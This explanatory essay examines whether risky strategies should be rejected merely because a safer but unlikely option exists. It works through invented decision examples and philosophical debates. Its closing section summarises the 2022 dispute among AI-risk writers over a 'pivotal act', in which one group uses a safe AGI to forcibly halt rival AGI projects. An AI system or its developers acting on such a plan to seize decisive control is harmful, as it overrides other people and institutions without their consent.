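# Whether high-variance strategies should be dismissed when safer alternatives are unlikely to work

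## What the dispute is about

A high-variance strategy is a plan whose possible results vary widely, so it may turn out much better or much worse than a cautious plan would. Few people would recommend one to somebody who is comfortably ahead. People disagree more about what somebody who is losing should do, when every available plan will probably fail and the cautious plan's main advantage is that its failure will be less dramatic. Some think a risky plan should then be seriously considered, and some go further and think it should be preferred. Others think poor prospects are a reason to take fewer wild risks. Gamblers, coaches and doctors all face versions of this question, and people worried about the risks of advanced AI have argued over it openly since at least 2018.

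Suppose a small conservation group is trying to save the last population of a species of frog from a fungal disease. The members expect to fail. They have a cautious plan, which is to treat the pond and keep visitors away, and they give it a 2% chance. They also have a drastic plan, which is to catch the surviving frogs and move them to a lake in the next valley. Their guesses about the move run from 5% to 20%, nobody has tried it with this species, and the frogs might carry the fungus to healthy animals already living in the lake. (The case is imaginary, numbers included.)

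Treating the pond is the safer alternative in the sense that it does little harm if it fails. The word "safer" can mislead, because a plan can be safe in this sense and still be unlikely to work. A group that treats the pond is being careful with the next valley, but it will almost certainly lose its frogs. If the group does nothing, the species dies out, so each plan has to improve on that outcome.

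### Three claims

One member might object to the move simply because the group has a safer option. According to the comparison claim, the mere existence of a safer alternative that is unlikely to work is not a reason to reject a high-variance strategy. The group still has to compare the two plans' chances of success and possible damage, and it may well find that the move is the worse choice.

The much stronger variance-seeking claim is that someone who is likely to fail should prefer plans with more widely spread results, counting the spread itself as an advantage. The opposing, variance-reducing claim is that a bleak outlook is a reason to choose plans with less widely spread results. Its supporters usually argue that desperate people misjudge their plans, do damage with them and use up the resources they would need to benefit from a lucky break.

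The variance-seeking claim does not follow from the comparison claim, though the two are easy to confuse because either can be used to defend the same risky plan. A person who dislikes risk in the ordinary sense would rather have fifty frogs survive for certain than accept an even chance of a hundred or none. The same person would probably take that even chance over a plan certain to leave only one frog alive. They would still dislike risk, but would gamble because the certain plan is so poor.

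A group can also accept the comparison claim and still choose the cautious plan. Suppose the members score rescuing the species at 100 and its ordinary extinction at 0. Treating the pond has a 2% chance of success, so it is worth 2 points. They give the move a 10% chance of success, which is worth 10 points, and a 5% chance of killing the frogs and also infecting the lake. If they score that outcome at minus 100, the move is worth 5 points overall and wins. If they score it at minus 200, the move is worth 0 and the pond wins. The two plans tie at minus 160. A member who chose minus 200 and voted for the pond rejected the move because it scored lower, not simply because a safer plan was available.

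Somebody who holds the variance-reducing claim can also accept the comparison claim. Much of what people say in favour of reducing variance is a prediction about how an honest comparison will turn out. The variance-seeking claim implies the comparison claim, because nobody can count a wide spread in a plan's favour and also reject the plan because a narrower one exists. Only the variance-seeking and variance-reducing claims contradict each other, and only if both refer to spread in the same thing.

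### Expected value, variance and threshold goals

The expected value of a plan is the sum of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose the group has two ways of carrying out a rescue, with different odds from before. A gentle rescue will leave either 40 or 60 frogs alive, with equal chances, and a bold rescue will leave either none or 100, also with equal chances. Both have an expected value of 50 frogs.

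The two rescues differ in variance, which is the average squared distance of the results from the expected value. Squaring stops distances above and below the expected value from cancelling out. Each result of the gentle rescue is 10 frogs from the expected value, so its variance is 100. Each result of the bold rescue is 50 frogs away, so its variance is 2,500.

MacIver (2014), in *The virtue of high variance approaches*, draws the same distinction between strategies that tend to do better on average and more variable ones that could turn out great or terrible. He models the result of a strategy as a draw from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and variance σ². Someone who cares only about expected value picks the strategy with the highest μ and ignores σ, so they would rate the gentle rescue and the bold one equally.

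A threshold goal breaks the tie. Such a goal is either met or missed, and the margin doesn't matter. For example, a candidate who wins by one vote takes the same seat as one who wins by ten thousand. If the frogs need a population of at least 80 to keep breeding, the gentle rescue has no chance of saving them and the bold one has an even chance. A third plan that reliably left 70 frogs would beat both on average but would never save the species. If the frogs needed only 30, the gentle rescue would be certain to succeed, while the bold one would still work only half the time.

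In a post the following month, MacIver (2014) describes the aim in such cases as maximising P(R ≥ t), the probability that the result R reaches the threshold t. If there is a strategy whose average result is above the threshold, he advises taking it and then making the variance as low as possible. If there isn't, he finds the choice between a better average and a wider spread more complicated, and this is where the variance-seeking claim is most likely to be right.

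Few real goals are pure thresholds. A species that survives with 81 frogs is worse off than one that survives with 800, and the next outbreak may wipe out the smaller population. Reasoning about thresholds therefore applies less to cases where the margin of success matters more.

### Spread in what?

Now suppose that the species either survives or does not, and that nothing else about the result matters to anyone. Write 1 for success and 0 for failure, and let p be the probability of success. The expected value is then simply p. With probability p the result lies 1 − p above that average, and with probability 1 − p it lies p below it. The variance is therefore

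p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

In this formula, the variance depends only on p, the chance of success. Two plans with the same p have the same variance, even if one looks riskier, and someone who already knows p learns nothing more from the variance.

On this reading, a plan with a 2% chance of success has a variance of 0.0196, and so does a plan with a 98% chance. A 10% plan has a variance of 0.09, and a 50% plan has the maximum, 0.25. Below 50%, variance rises with the chance of success, so advice to seek variance amounts to advice to seek success, which nobody disputes. Above 50%, a patient following the same advice would prefer an operation that works half the time to one that works 98% of the time. The variance-reducing claim is also implausible, because it implies that the frog group should prefer a 2% plan to a 10% plan for its lower variance, and should prefer doing nothing to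 either.

Uncertainty about p does not make the spread matter again. Suppose the members think the move's true chance of success is either 5% or 20%, and consider the two equally likely. If they have one attempt and are willing to average over their guesses, they should act as if they knew the chance was 12.5%. The uncertainty matters if they can find out more before they commit. It also matters if guesses of this kind tend to be too high, but then the problem is that 12.5% is an overestimate.

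It follows that people who disagree about variance must have in mind either a spread in something that comes before the final outcome, or a third outcome worse than ordinary failure. (They may also be disagreeing about p and calling it variance, which happens.)

In a game, the score comes before the outcome. A side that is behind can care a great deal about how widely the score might swing, because the swing affects its chance of winning. In other settings, what comes before the outcome may be the money or time left for another attempt. In writing on AI risk, it is often the log odds of success, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure. An even chance has log odds of 0, and a 2% chance has log odds of about −3.9. Doubling the odds always adds about 0.69 to the log odds.

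Whether a high-variance bet looks worth taking can depend on which quantity is averaged. A group with a 2% chance of success might be offered an even bet that will either double its odds or halve them. The bet gains nothing on average in log odds, because the steps up and down are equal. But the group's probability of success becomes about 3.9% or about 1.0%, which averages nearly 2.5%, so it should accept. Another group, facing a 32% risk of disaster, might be offered an even bet that will either halve the risk or double it. The risk becomes 16% or 64%, an average of 40%, so this group should refuse. Both bets are balanced on a logarithmic scale, but only the first improves the group's average chances, so high variance alone is not a reason for or against a plan.

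A third possible outcome changes the problem because two plans can then have the same chance of success but differ in what happens when they fail. A plan with a 10% chance of saving the frogs that otherwise leaves them to die, as they would have anyway, is plainly better than a plan with the same chance that may also infect the lake. The second plan has a wider spread of outcomes, but it is worse because all of the extra spread is on the bad side, not because the spread is wider.

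A post about charitable giving, *when the downside is limited and the upside is not variance*, also ties the value of variance to the shape of the results. It holds that variance is good when the possible loss is small and bounded and the possible gain is very high, as in venture investing. When the results are close to symmetrical, only the mean matters, and when losses hurt out of proportion to their size, variance is bad. The venture example is weak support for seeking variance, because widening the gains while losses stay capped also raises the average, so an investor who cared only about expected value would make the same choice. Much of the dispute depends on the factual question of whether a group that expects to fail really has nothing further to lose.

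### Where people have argued about it

Most of the explicit debate took place in blog posts and comment threads about AI risk.

Ngo's *Some cruxes on impactful alternatives to AI policy work* (2018) wrote up a public discussion of whether people should go into AI policy work, with Ngo as the optimist and Ben Pace as the pessimist. A commenter suggested that the two might simply disagree about whether the world was above or below the threshold for survival. On 1 April 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a post on "Death With Dignity", arguing that humanity would very probably not survive advanced AI and that people should keep improving its log odds without pretending that some desperate scheme would work. According to Secular Solstice's *Pascal Cuts Both Ways*, the date is a reason to take the post with some salt. Ladish's *Don't die with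 dignity; instead play to your outs* kept Yudkowsky's strategy but objected to the mood, and suggested looking for outs as card players do, meaning developments, often unlikely, that would still allow a win. Zvi's *AI #132 Part 2* (2025), an instalment of a newsletter on AI, complained that single individuals control the AI developers Meta and xAI. In September 2025, Radford Neal asked in the comments whether this might be comparatively good news. In the argument that followed, one side held that more variable conduct among developers gives at least a chance of escape if the default outcome is disaster, while the other feared that a single reckless company could decide the result for everyone.

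## How an unlikely safer option should enter the comparison

Someone who accepts the comparison claim still has to decide how much an unlikely safer option should count. The claim rests on an argument with three premises:

1. People choosing between plans should weigh each plan's possible results by how likely they are and how good or bad they would be.
2. A safer alternative that will probably fail is worth only slightly more than doing nothing, because it does no harm but seldom does any good.
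3. A risky plan can be worth more than that, even after people count the damage it might do.

If all of this is true, the mere existence of the safer alternative does not rule out the risky plan.

People who think certain acts are wrong whatever the odds will not want to weigh results in this way. But they would reject a plan that involved such an act even if there were no safer plan, so their objection doesn't depend on the alternative. A rule that people may risk serious harm only as a last resort is a better counterexample, because under that rule the alternative does matter. The rule is plausible when the safer option has a decent chance of achieving the same thing. If any chance at all were enough, a surgeon could not operate on a dying patient while any safer remedy, however unlikely to work, remained untried.

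### A worked example

Imagine a small theatre that will close at the end of the season unless it finds money. The manager can apply to the town council for a grant, which has a 3% chance of saving the theatre and does no harm if it fails. Or she can borrow money to stage an expensive musical. The musical has an 8% chance of saving the theatre and a 5% chance of leaving it closed with the staff's wages unpaid. In the remaining 87% of cases the theatre closes with its debts settled, just as it would have if she had done nothing. (The theatre and its odds are invented.)

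A rescue scores 1, an ordinary closure scores 0 and a closure with unpaid wages scores −L. The manager has to choose L herself. If she would be equally happy with an ordinary closure and a coin toss between a rescue and unpaid wages, her L is 1. If she would refuse the coin toss, her L is higher than 1.

The grant application is then worth 0.03 and the musical is worth 0.08 − 0.05L. The musical is the better choice only if

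0.08 − 0.05L > 0.03,

that is, if L is below 1.

Without the grant, the musical would only have to beat an ordinary closure, which it would do for any L below 1.6. A grant application with a 3% chance of success lowers that limit by more than a third, because each percentage point lowers it by 0.2. If L is 1.2, for example, the musical is worth 0.02. It would beat a grant with a 1% chance but lose to one with a 3% chance, so a manager who treats both chances as negligible will miss the difference that decides her choice. A 3% chance is small, but it matters here because the musical is only five percentage points more likely to work.

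The result is just as sensitive to the estimate for the musical. If desperation has made the manager too hopeful and the musical's real chance of success is 5%, the limit on L falls to 0.4.

She might tell her staff that the grant won't come through, so they have to stage the musical. This is no better than arguing that they shouldn't risk the musical because they can apply for a grant. In both cases she has said nothing about whether the musical is any good. If L is 2, the musical is worth −0.02, and she should close the theatre quietly rather than stage it, even if the grant has no chance. The musical also has to beat any other plan she could come up with.

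Some supporters of research into geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the environment on a global scale, argue in this way. They say that deep cuts in emissions would be best but are unlikely, so the world may have to choose between geoengineering and catastrophe, and should prepare for the lesser evil. Gardiner (2009), in *Is 'Arming the Future' with Geoengineering Really the Lesser Evil?*, objects that the argument makes many contentious assumptions and that its conclusions are too narrow. Even if deep cuts are unlikely, supporters would still have to show that no other options remain and that geoengineering would do less damage than it prevents.

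### Trying the safer plan first

The manager may not have to choose. If the council answers in March and the lender will still lend in April, she can apply for the grant and stage the musical only if the council refuses. There is a 97% chance that she will need the musical, so this sequence is worth

0.03 + 0.97(0.08 − 0.05L) = 0.1076 − 0.0485L.

The sequence is better than skipping the grant and going straight to the musical, whatever L is. It is also better than the grant application alone if L is below 1.6. The limit goes back up from 1 to 1.6 because the grant has already failed by April, so the musical only has to be better than an ordinary closure. A manager whose L is 1.2 should not skip the grant application to stage the musical, but should be willing to stage it if the grant fails.

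She could also stage the musical first and apply for the grant if the theatre is about to close with its debts settled. Assuming that the council won't help a theatre that owes its staff money, this order is worth

0.08 − 0.05L + 0.87 × 0.03 = 0.1061 − 0.05L.

| Plan | L = 0.5 | L = 1.2 | L = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grant only | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| Musical only | 0.055 | 0.020 | −0.020 |
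| Grant first, then musical | 0.083 | 0.049 | 0.011 |
| Musical first, then grant | 0.081 | 0.046 | 0.006 |

Applying for the grant first is slightly better, because a disastrous musical would also end her chance of a grant. The advantage is 0.0015(1 + L), which a small drawback to waiting could cancel. If L is 0.5 and waiting for the council would cut the musical's chance of success from 8% to less than about 7.8%, she should start with the musical.

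The case for waiting is much stronger if starting the musical ruins the grant application, perhaps because the council never funds theatres with large loans. With L still at 0.5, she should then wait unless the delay would cut the musical's chance below about 5.1%.

When the risky plan destroys the safer one, the lost 3% counts against it. If L is 1.2, the musical is worth 0.02, but staging it means losing an application worth 0.03, so it isn't worth staging. This loss is easy to overlook when somebody else is running the safer plan. A director who books the musical without asking may not know that a colleague has spent the winter on the application. The manager should subtract the 3% only once, though, and a direct comparison of the musical with the grant already includes it.

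The value of the sequence also depends on what she learns from a refusal. If the council turns her down because hardly anyone in the town goes to the theatre, the musical's chance of success is probably below 8%. The calculation assumes that the application doesn't use up money she would need for the musical.

### Comparing a real plan with an ideal one

In *Information and Efficiency* (1969), the economist Harold Demsetz objected to what he called the nirvana approach, judging real arrangements against ideal ones. In a passage reprinted in Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021), he says that people who take this approach find a discrepancy between the ideal and the real and conclude that the real arrangement is inefficient. He preferred a "comparative institution" approach, in which economists ask which of the real alternatives would cope best with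 the problem.

Demsetz was criticising his fellow economist Kenneth Arrow, who had shown how a free market might produce too little innovation. According to Econlib's *Biography of Harold Demsetz*, Demsetz conceded that ideal government intervention might improve matters, but said Arrow had not shown that actual intervention would. He thought the nirvana approach made people prone to three fallacies: "the grass is always greener" (roughly, assuming that an untried arrangement must be better), "the free lunch" (that it will have no drawbacks) and "the people could be different" (that it will work because everyone will start behaving well).

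The theatre manager would make this mistake if she rejected the musical because a rich patron could save the theatre at no risk, when she has no rich patron. She would also make it if she dismissed the grant because it has only a 3% chance of saving the theatre, since the musical's chance is not much higher.

Demsetz did allow economists to use an ideal as a standard, provided they measured every practical option against it and chose the one that came closest. Compared with a certain rescue, which is worth 1, the grant falls short by 0.97 and the musical by 0.92 + 0.05L. The musical comes closer if L is below 1, the same answer as before.

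Even Demsetz may not have followed his own advice. Cole (2013), in *Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis*, calls Demsetz's 1967 paper on property rights a perfect example of the nirvana approach, because it analysed a single institution while claiming to compare several.

### Options that only seem to exist

An unrealistic option is harder to spot when nobody has labelled it an ideal. In *Lies, Damn Lies, and Fabricated Options*, Sabien (2021) argues that people who disagree or face a hard decision often consider at least one option that isn't available, which he calls a fabricated option. Some fabricated options are actions nobody could take, while others are possible actions that people expect to have unrealistic results.

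One of Sabien's examples is price gouging, which means charging far more than usual for necessities after a disaster. Suppose toilet paper rises to $100 a roll and lawmakers consider banning such increases. As Sabien describes it, they expect bad people to go on overcharging if they do nothing, and shops to sell toilet paper at a reasonable price if they pass the ban. If those are the two possible outcomes, the ban is obviously better.

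But the price has risen because supplies are short or have become difficult and dangerous to deliver, and a ban changes neither. Sabien thinks the real choice is between scarce, expensive toilet paper and none at all. The lawmakers can pass the ban, but they can't get the result they imagined. Comparing the high prices with that result makes the better of the two real options look worse than it is.

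Several readers disputed the example in the comments. One compared limits on prices with the limits on withdrawals that stop a panic from emptying a bank, and argued that supplies might last if people didn't hoard. Another replied that the purpose of a price limit doesn't matter if the result is empty shelves. If the first reader is right about some shortages, the lawmakers' option was real in those cases, though less likely to work than they supposed. Calling an option fabricated is a claim about what would happen, so it needs evidence. Sabien himself says some versions of these laws do a little good.

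The theatre's staff might fabricate an option by assuming that everyone will work unpaid until audiences return. Their real options would all look unattractive next to it. According to Sabien, people who compare a real option that is dull or has drawbacks with a fabricated one tend to reject the real one, even when it is the best they have, and may end up with something worse.

### Ending the search too early

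A fabricated option can still help somebody find a real one. Another commenter on Sabien's essay pointed out that people often solve a hard problem by ignoring one constraint and then checking how hard it would be to loosen. The theatre's staff can't work unpaid forever, but some of them might agree to wait a month for their wages. The manager could use that month's money to put on a small show and borrow much less. Suppose the small show has a 6% chance of saving the theatre and a 1% chance of leaving wages unpaid. It is then worth 0.06 − 0.01L, which beats both the musical and the grant if L is between 0.5 and 3.

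A manager who stopped looking after finding two plans would never have considered a third. *The Third Alternative* (Yudkowsky, 2007) discusses the argument that children should believe in Santa Claus because it gives them a sense of wonder and encourages them to behave well. Yudkowsky points out that even if the belief is better than nothing, it may not be the best policy, since children could also get a sense of wonder from watching a Space Shuttle launch, and praise might do more for their behaviour than presents.

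Similarly, the musical's supporters could truthfully say it is better than an ordinary closure for any L below 1.6. But if L is 1, the small show is worth 0.05, while the musical and the grant application are worth 0.03 each.

Yudkowsky thinks that people's motives affect when they stop searching. They keep looking if the best policy they have found would require a personal sacrifice, but stop when they find a convenient one with some benefit they can defend, and may then resist suggestions to resume. He recommends spending five minutes, timed by the clock, trying to think of something better. This advice applies as much to cautious people as to reckless ones, because a harmless grant application is easy to defend to the trustees.

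He accepts that every search has to end, since nobody can look at every house in a city before buying one. Suppose L is 1 and the manager thinks she has a one in ten chance of finding a plan as good as the small show. Finding it would gain her 0.02, so the search is worth about 0.002. She has reason to search unless the delay would reduce her existing plan's chance of success by more than about a fifth of a percentage point, which five minutes are unlikely to do.

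### Impossible and improbable options

Demsetz and Sabien both warn against options that can't happen or can't have the results people imagine, but neither gives a reason to ignore an option because it is unlikely. A grant application with a 3% chance of success is a real option, so it should enter the comparison with a probability of 0.03, while an application that the council's rules forbid should enter with a probability of 0.

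If the manager can carry out only one of her original two plans, this distinction affects her choice when L is between 1 and 1.6. If L is 0.5, the musical is better either way, so the staff don't need to settle whether the grant is realistic. If L is 1.2 and the grant has a 3% chance, dismissing it as impossible would lead her to choose a musical worth 0.02 over a grant worth 0.03. But if the grant is impossible and she assumes it has a 3% chance, she would give up the musical for a plan that cannot succeed.

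She may not know which kind of option she has. She might see a 30% chance that the council's rules allow grants to private theatres, and a 10% chance of getting one if they do. The combined chance of 3% already includes her doubt about whether a grant is possible, so she shouldn't lower it again for that doubt. She could also call the council to ask. If the rules allow a grant, the application has a 10% chance and beats the musical whatever L is. If they don't, the musical only has to beat an ordinary closure. With L at 1.2, calling raises the value of her position from 0.03 to 0.044 (0.3 × 0.10 + 0.7 × 0.02).

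Sabien seems to have become more careful about declaring options impossible. In one of his examples, a friend is worn out from several years of trying to help a partner with severe mental health problems. In the original essay, he wrote that it was clear that saving the partner was no longer a real option. In his abridged version for the website Clearer Thinking, he wrote only that this was plausible. The friend might give up on the partner either way, but if saving the partner may still be possible, the friend would be giving up a small chance and should weigh it against the harm of continuing.

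Words such as "unrealistic" and "infeasible" make it easy to confuse the two kinds of option. Cowen (2007), in *The Importance of Defining the Feasible Set*, argues that feasibility is usually a matter of degree. People could give another 0.1% of their income to charity, and nobody should expect them all to give 70%, but no exact figure in between marks the point where giving more becomes infeasible. He also notes that almost anyone can call a reform too utopian. The dairy lobby could say it about abolishing milk price supports, on the grounds that it hasn't happened yet.

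Cowen also distinguishes feasibility from probability. A shopper could spend a month's budget on things they don't want, which is feasible but extremely improbable. He warns against multiplying the value of an outcome by its feasibility, because nobody has a numerical scale for feasibility. The theatre calculation avoids this problem only if 3% is the manager's honest estimate of how often such an application would succeed. If she wrote down a low number because the grant felt not very feasible, she can learn very little from the calculation.

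In *Political Feasibility*, Gilabert and Lawford-Smith call a state of affairs feasible, roughly, if people could bring it about. They use a yes-or-no test to exclude options that conflict with a hard constraint, and they rank the rest by how likely success would be. Only an option that fails the yes-or-no test belongs with the fabricated ones. *Analyzing Feasibility Constraints* raises the objection that judging feasibility by the chance of success if people try leaves out whatever stops them from trying. The council may have enough money to save the theatre and no rule against doing so, in which case the manager's 3% is mostly a guess about what the councillors will choose.

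## When the safer option depends on what people choose

Many safer options, like the theatre's grant, are unlikely to work mainly because the people who could make them work probably won't choose to. A heart patient could keep to a strict diet for years, and two governments could sign a treaty next month, but anyone who knows them may doubt that they will. These options aren't fabricated, because the people involved are able to carry them out, but it is less clear how much an option should count if they almost certainly won't.

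### What someone could do and what they would do

Moral philosophers have debated a version of this problem since the 1970s. Their standard case is Professor Procrastinate, which Holly Smith introduced in 1978 and Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter took up in 1986. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), a graduate student asks the professor to review a paper before an important job talk. If the professor agrees and writes the review, the student will get a first-rate job offer. If she declines, the student will get mediocre comments from someone else and a second-rate offer. If she agrees but never writes the review, the student will get no offer. The professor is able to write the review, but she wouldn't do it even if she agreed to.

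Possibilists think she should agree, because agreeing is part of the best course available to her. Actualists think she should decline, because they judge each option by what would actually happen if she took it. Suppose the first-rate offer is worth 10, the second-rate offer 6 and no offer 0. A possibilist compares 10 for agreeing with 6 for declining, while an actualist compares 0 with 6. They need not disagree about any of the facts, including that she could write the review.

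The main objection to possibilism is that following it can lead to the worst result. If the professor does her supposed duty and agrees, the student ends up with nothing. A friend who knew her habits would surely tell her to decline. Possibilists can accept this and still hold that the friend's advice is false. The philosopher Fred Feldman compares the case to that of a child who always does the opposite of what he is told. If hundreds of lives depend on the child turning right, nobody should tell him to turn right, even though he ought to. Possibilists can also say that the professor has a conditional duty to decline, given that she won't write the review. This second reply concedes most of what matters to somebody choosing a plan, because the conditional duty is the one they need to know about.

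Actualism, by contrast, excuses people too easily. The professor escapes a duty to help the student only because she is disposed to behave badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a murderer who will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today. He could kill nobody on either day, but actualists have to say he should kill someone today.

Jackson and Pargetter, both actualists, try to soften this by relating each duty to a set of options. If the options are whole courses of action, the professor ought to agree and write the review. If the options are only to agree or decline, she ought to decline. She can't fulfill both duties, but she could avoid violating either, because she would have no duty to decline if she were going to write the review. One complaint is that this view gives her no way to decide which duty to act on when the student is waiting for an answer.

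Most of this debate assumes that there is a fact about what the professor would do. *Probabilism* offers a solution meant to fit the idea that people are free only if their future is still open. In practice, the professor and her friend can only estimate how likely she is to write the review. If the chance is q, agreeing is worth 10q, which is better than declining only if q is above 60%. Because the professor is able to write the review, q isn't zero by definition, but no one can tell from this how high q is.

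### One's own future choices

Suppose the heart patient can have an operation with a 70% chance of curing him and a 5% chance of killing him. In the remaining cases he is no better or worse off. The safer alternative is a strict diet, which would work 80% of the time if he kept to it. He has given up on three diets already and thinks he has a 10% chance of keeping to this one, so its overall chance of success is 8%. (These numbers are invented, as are those for the villages below.)

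If he judges the diet by what he could do, it has the better chance of success and no risk of death, so he should refuse the operation. But he would then probably abandon the diet by the spring and be left with neither treatment. People seem to find actualism most convincing in cases like this, where someone's own interests are at stake. The philosopher Christopher Woodard imagines a nervous flyer who would not board the plane if he bought a ticket, and finds it hard to believe that this is irrelevant to whether he should buy one.

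But the patient shouldn't treat his 10% as fixed. Philosophers known as securitists ask what a person can secure by what they intend now. A resolution tonight may not secure ten years of self-control, but he can sign up for a supervised programme. If 60% of patients like him complete the programme, the diet's chance of success rises to 48%.

If a cure scores 1, no change scores 0 and death during the operation scores −L, the operation is worth 0.70 − 0.05L. It beats a diet with an 8% chance of working if L is below 12.4, but it beats one with a 48% chance only if L is below 4.4. With an L of 8, he should have the operation if the only other option is a resolution to diet, and refuse it if he can join the programme.

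Possibilists may undervalue the programme. A similar case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy involves Apathetic Andy, who could donate to charity tomorrow whether he spends tonight playing video games or reading the moral philosopher Peter Singer, but will donate only if he reads Singer. Possibilists have to allow him to play the games, since playing and then donating is one of the best courses of action open to him, while an actualist would tell him to read.

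### Other people's choices

Securitists think that when people decide what to do now, they should hold fixed the parts of their own future they can't secure, just as they would other people's futures. On this view, the professor's review is like a promise from an unreliable colleague.

Possibilism, however, gives an individual less reason to count on other people than it might seem. According to Michael Zimmerman, a defender of the view, what matters is what a person can control. Of the two reviews, the professor can write only her own. If several countries could solve a problem together, possibilists may conclude that the countries as a group ought to do so, but it doesn't follow that one country should act as though the others had already agreed.

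In *The Difference We Make*, Forcehimes and Semrau (2015) give the example of carbon emissions. If many people cut their emissions, the benefits will be significant, but someone who does so alone makes a sacrifice for no benefit. So whether each person has a reason to cut their emissions seems to depend on what the others do.

Treating other people's choices as fixed is sensible if they will never hear what you decided or wouldn't care, but it is a mistake if they are trying to predict you, because their choices then depend partly on what they expect you to do. What they expect depends in turn on what you expect them to do.

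### How "nobody will agree" can make itself true

In this example, two villages lie below a dam that is about to fail. Each mayor has to decide tonight, without knowing what the other will do, whether the village's workers will repair the dam or dig a channel to carry the water past their own houses. The repair needs both crews. The table gives a village's chance of escaping the flood.

| | Neighbour repairs | Neighbour digs |
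|---|---|---|
| Repair | 80% | 0% |
| Dig | 20% | 20% |

If a mayor thinks the neighbouring crew will come with probability q, repairing the dam gives the village a chance of 0.8q. This is better than digging if q is above 25%.

Suppose both mayors put q at 20%. Repairing then seems to offer a 16% chance, so they both dig, and each village has a 20% chance of escaping. In the morning each mayor sees the other's channel and feels that the pessimism was justified. Each was right about what the other would do, but only because the other was just as pessimistic. If both had put q at 30%, with nothing else changed, repairing would have seemed to offer a 24% chance, so both would have sent their crews to the dam, and each village would have had an 80% chance of escaping.

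A mayor can also cause the refusal they predicted by preparing for it. If one mayor orders digging equipment and the other hears about it, the second will stop expecting help and start digging too. The first mayor might have put the chance of the other helping at 40%, which was high enough to justify the repair, and ordered the equipment only as a precaution. Once the other mayor hears about the order, that estimate should be close to zero.

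The same process can work in the other direction. If one crew can reach the dam first and the neighbour can see it there, the neighbour will do better by joining in. Even a mayor who thinks there is only a 60% chance that the neighbour will respond sensibly should send the crew, since 60% of 80% is 48%.

Adding more villages makes cooperation more fragile. If the repair needs five crews, the other four all have to come. If their decisions are independent, a mayor who thinks each is about 71% likely to come should put the chance that all four come at only about 25%.

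Cooperation can also fail for reasons other than a lack of confidence. Suppose one crew working on the dam could delay the flood long enough for the other village to dig a much better channel, which would give the digging village a 90% chance. Each village would then do better by digging whatever its neighbour did. Digging would raise its chance from 80% to 90% if the neighbour repaired the dam, and from 0% to 20% if the neighbour dug. Both mayors would dig even if they trusted each other completely, so a pessimistic forecast would be correct but wouldn't cause the failure. To cooperate, they would need some way to enforce an agreement. A fine for digging that the mayors counted as equal to 15 percentage points would recreate the original problem, in which each wants to do whatever the other does. If the fine were worth more than 20 points, both would repair the dam even without trusting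 each other.

Somebody who says that nobody will agree may mean that the others would refuse even if they expected everyone else to join, or that the others are waiting for reassurance that enough people will join. A low estimate of the chance of agreement is a good reason to act alone in the first case, but in the second it may be possible to raise the estimate with little effort.

### The dispute over pivotal acts

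People who worry about advanced AI had a similar argument in 2022. Many of them feared that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people, could cause human extinction if its developers failed to make it safe. Some thought that whoever first built a safe AGI should use it to stop all other AGI projects by force. This would be a "pivotal act", a single act large enough to move humanity from a dangerous path onto a safer one.

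In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), Andrew Critch accepted two of the premises behind this idea. He agreed that AGI could cause extinction, and that if the first group built a safe AGI but other projects were allowed to continue, one of them would probably build an unsafe AGI. He wanted to change only one phrase in the second premise, so that it referred to the world allowing those projects to continue, rather than the first group allowing it. He argued that the two premises don't imply that the first group has to stop the others itself. A company would probably develop other surprising capabilities before AGI, and it could demonstrate them to neutral, influential outsiders who hadn't believed they were possible. Those outsiders could then help bring in regulation.

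Critch also thought that merely intending to carry out a pivotal act does harm. A group with such a plan has to recruit people who can tolerate a hostile stance towards the rest of the world. Other institutions will be reluctant to work with it, and its own staff may come to distrust each other. Competitors who hear of the plan will be afraid and will take more risks to get there first. If the group does acquire a powerful technology, it will feel pressure to use it quickly, before anybody can stop it. The group is like the mayor in the village example who orders digging equipment as a precaution.

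One commenter replied that supporters of pivotal acts were just much more pessimistic than Critch about persuading global institutions to act, and weren't committing a fallacy. They pictured a world like today's, where they were worried about AGI and most organisations weren't. Telling them that this is the United Nations' job is no use if they can't get the United Nations to care. Another commenter suspected that many supporters would admit that a pivotal act was unlikely to work, but thought regulation was even less likely to.

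This is the comparison claim applied to regulation, and it is a reasonable reply, but it assumes that the plan doesn't affect the chance of regulation, which Critch disputed. Suppose a group gives regulation a 4% chance of working, and preparing for a pivotal act would reduce that to 1%. If the group would use the act only after regulation had failed, preparing improves the overall chance of success if the act is more than about 3% likely to work. The group also has to weigh this improvement against the damage the act might do if it went wrong. So a supporter could accept everything Critch said about fear and racing and still favour preparing, but would have to say how large those effects are.

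A third commenter saw the choice as a matter of degree, arguing that a plan needs some technical and some political ability, and that having less of one means needing more of the other. Critch welcomed this and said he had considered writing a follow-up about the trade-off.

Two months after the first post, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (Critch, 2022) argued that humanity should still try to make a decisive change of direction, but through many people and institutions. Critch called this a pivotal process, and didn't predict that it would succeed. He thought it would be safer than a single group's act because it could happen piece by piece. He also thought it would be more practical, despite the extra coordination, because it wouldn't keep alarming everyone else or require a laboratory full of people willing to override other people's boundaries.

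He gave the example of a worldwide system of defences against runaway AI, with different states and companies building different parts. Yudkowsky objected that this sounded less frightening only because it was vague. Somebody would have to monitor computers everywhere, deal with countries that refused and be trusted with the resulting power. Yudkowsky said he had deliberately described his own example of a pivotal act frankly so that people could see how frightening such acts are. Comparing a detailed act with a sketch of a process is unfair in the way Demsetz complained about, because the sketch leaves out whatever would go wrong. The process may still be less dangerous than the act, since Yudkowsky's objection doesn't show otherwise.

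Rob Bensinger, who largely shared Yudkowsky's view, wrote that people should obviously choose a process if it turned out to be the most likely way to succeed, but he objected to considering only processes. He guessed that something more like a single act would be necessary, and he worried that a plan with many steps and participants would move too slowly and that its flaws would be hard to see. He argued that ruling out pivotal acts in advance would mean choosing to give up if one proved necessary.

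Bensinger also distinguished between two meanings of "safer". A choice can be less likely to cause a bad outcome, or less likely to be followed by one. His example was American regulators blocking COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic. This reduced the harm faulty tests might do, but the lack of testing led to much more harm. In the same way, an AI project that renounces pivotal acts may become less dangerous itself without making a global disaster any less likely.

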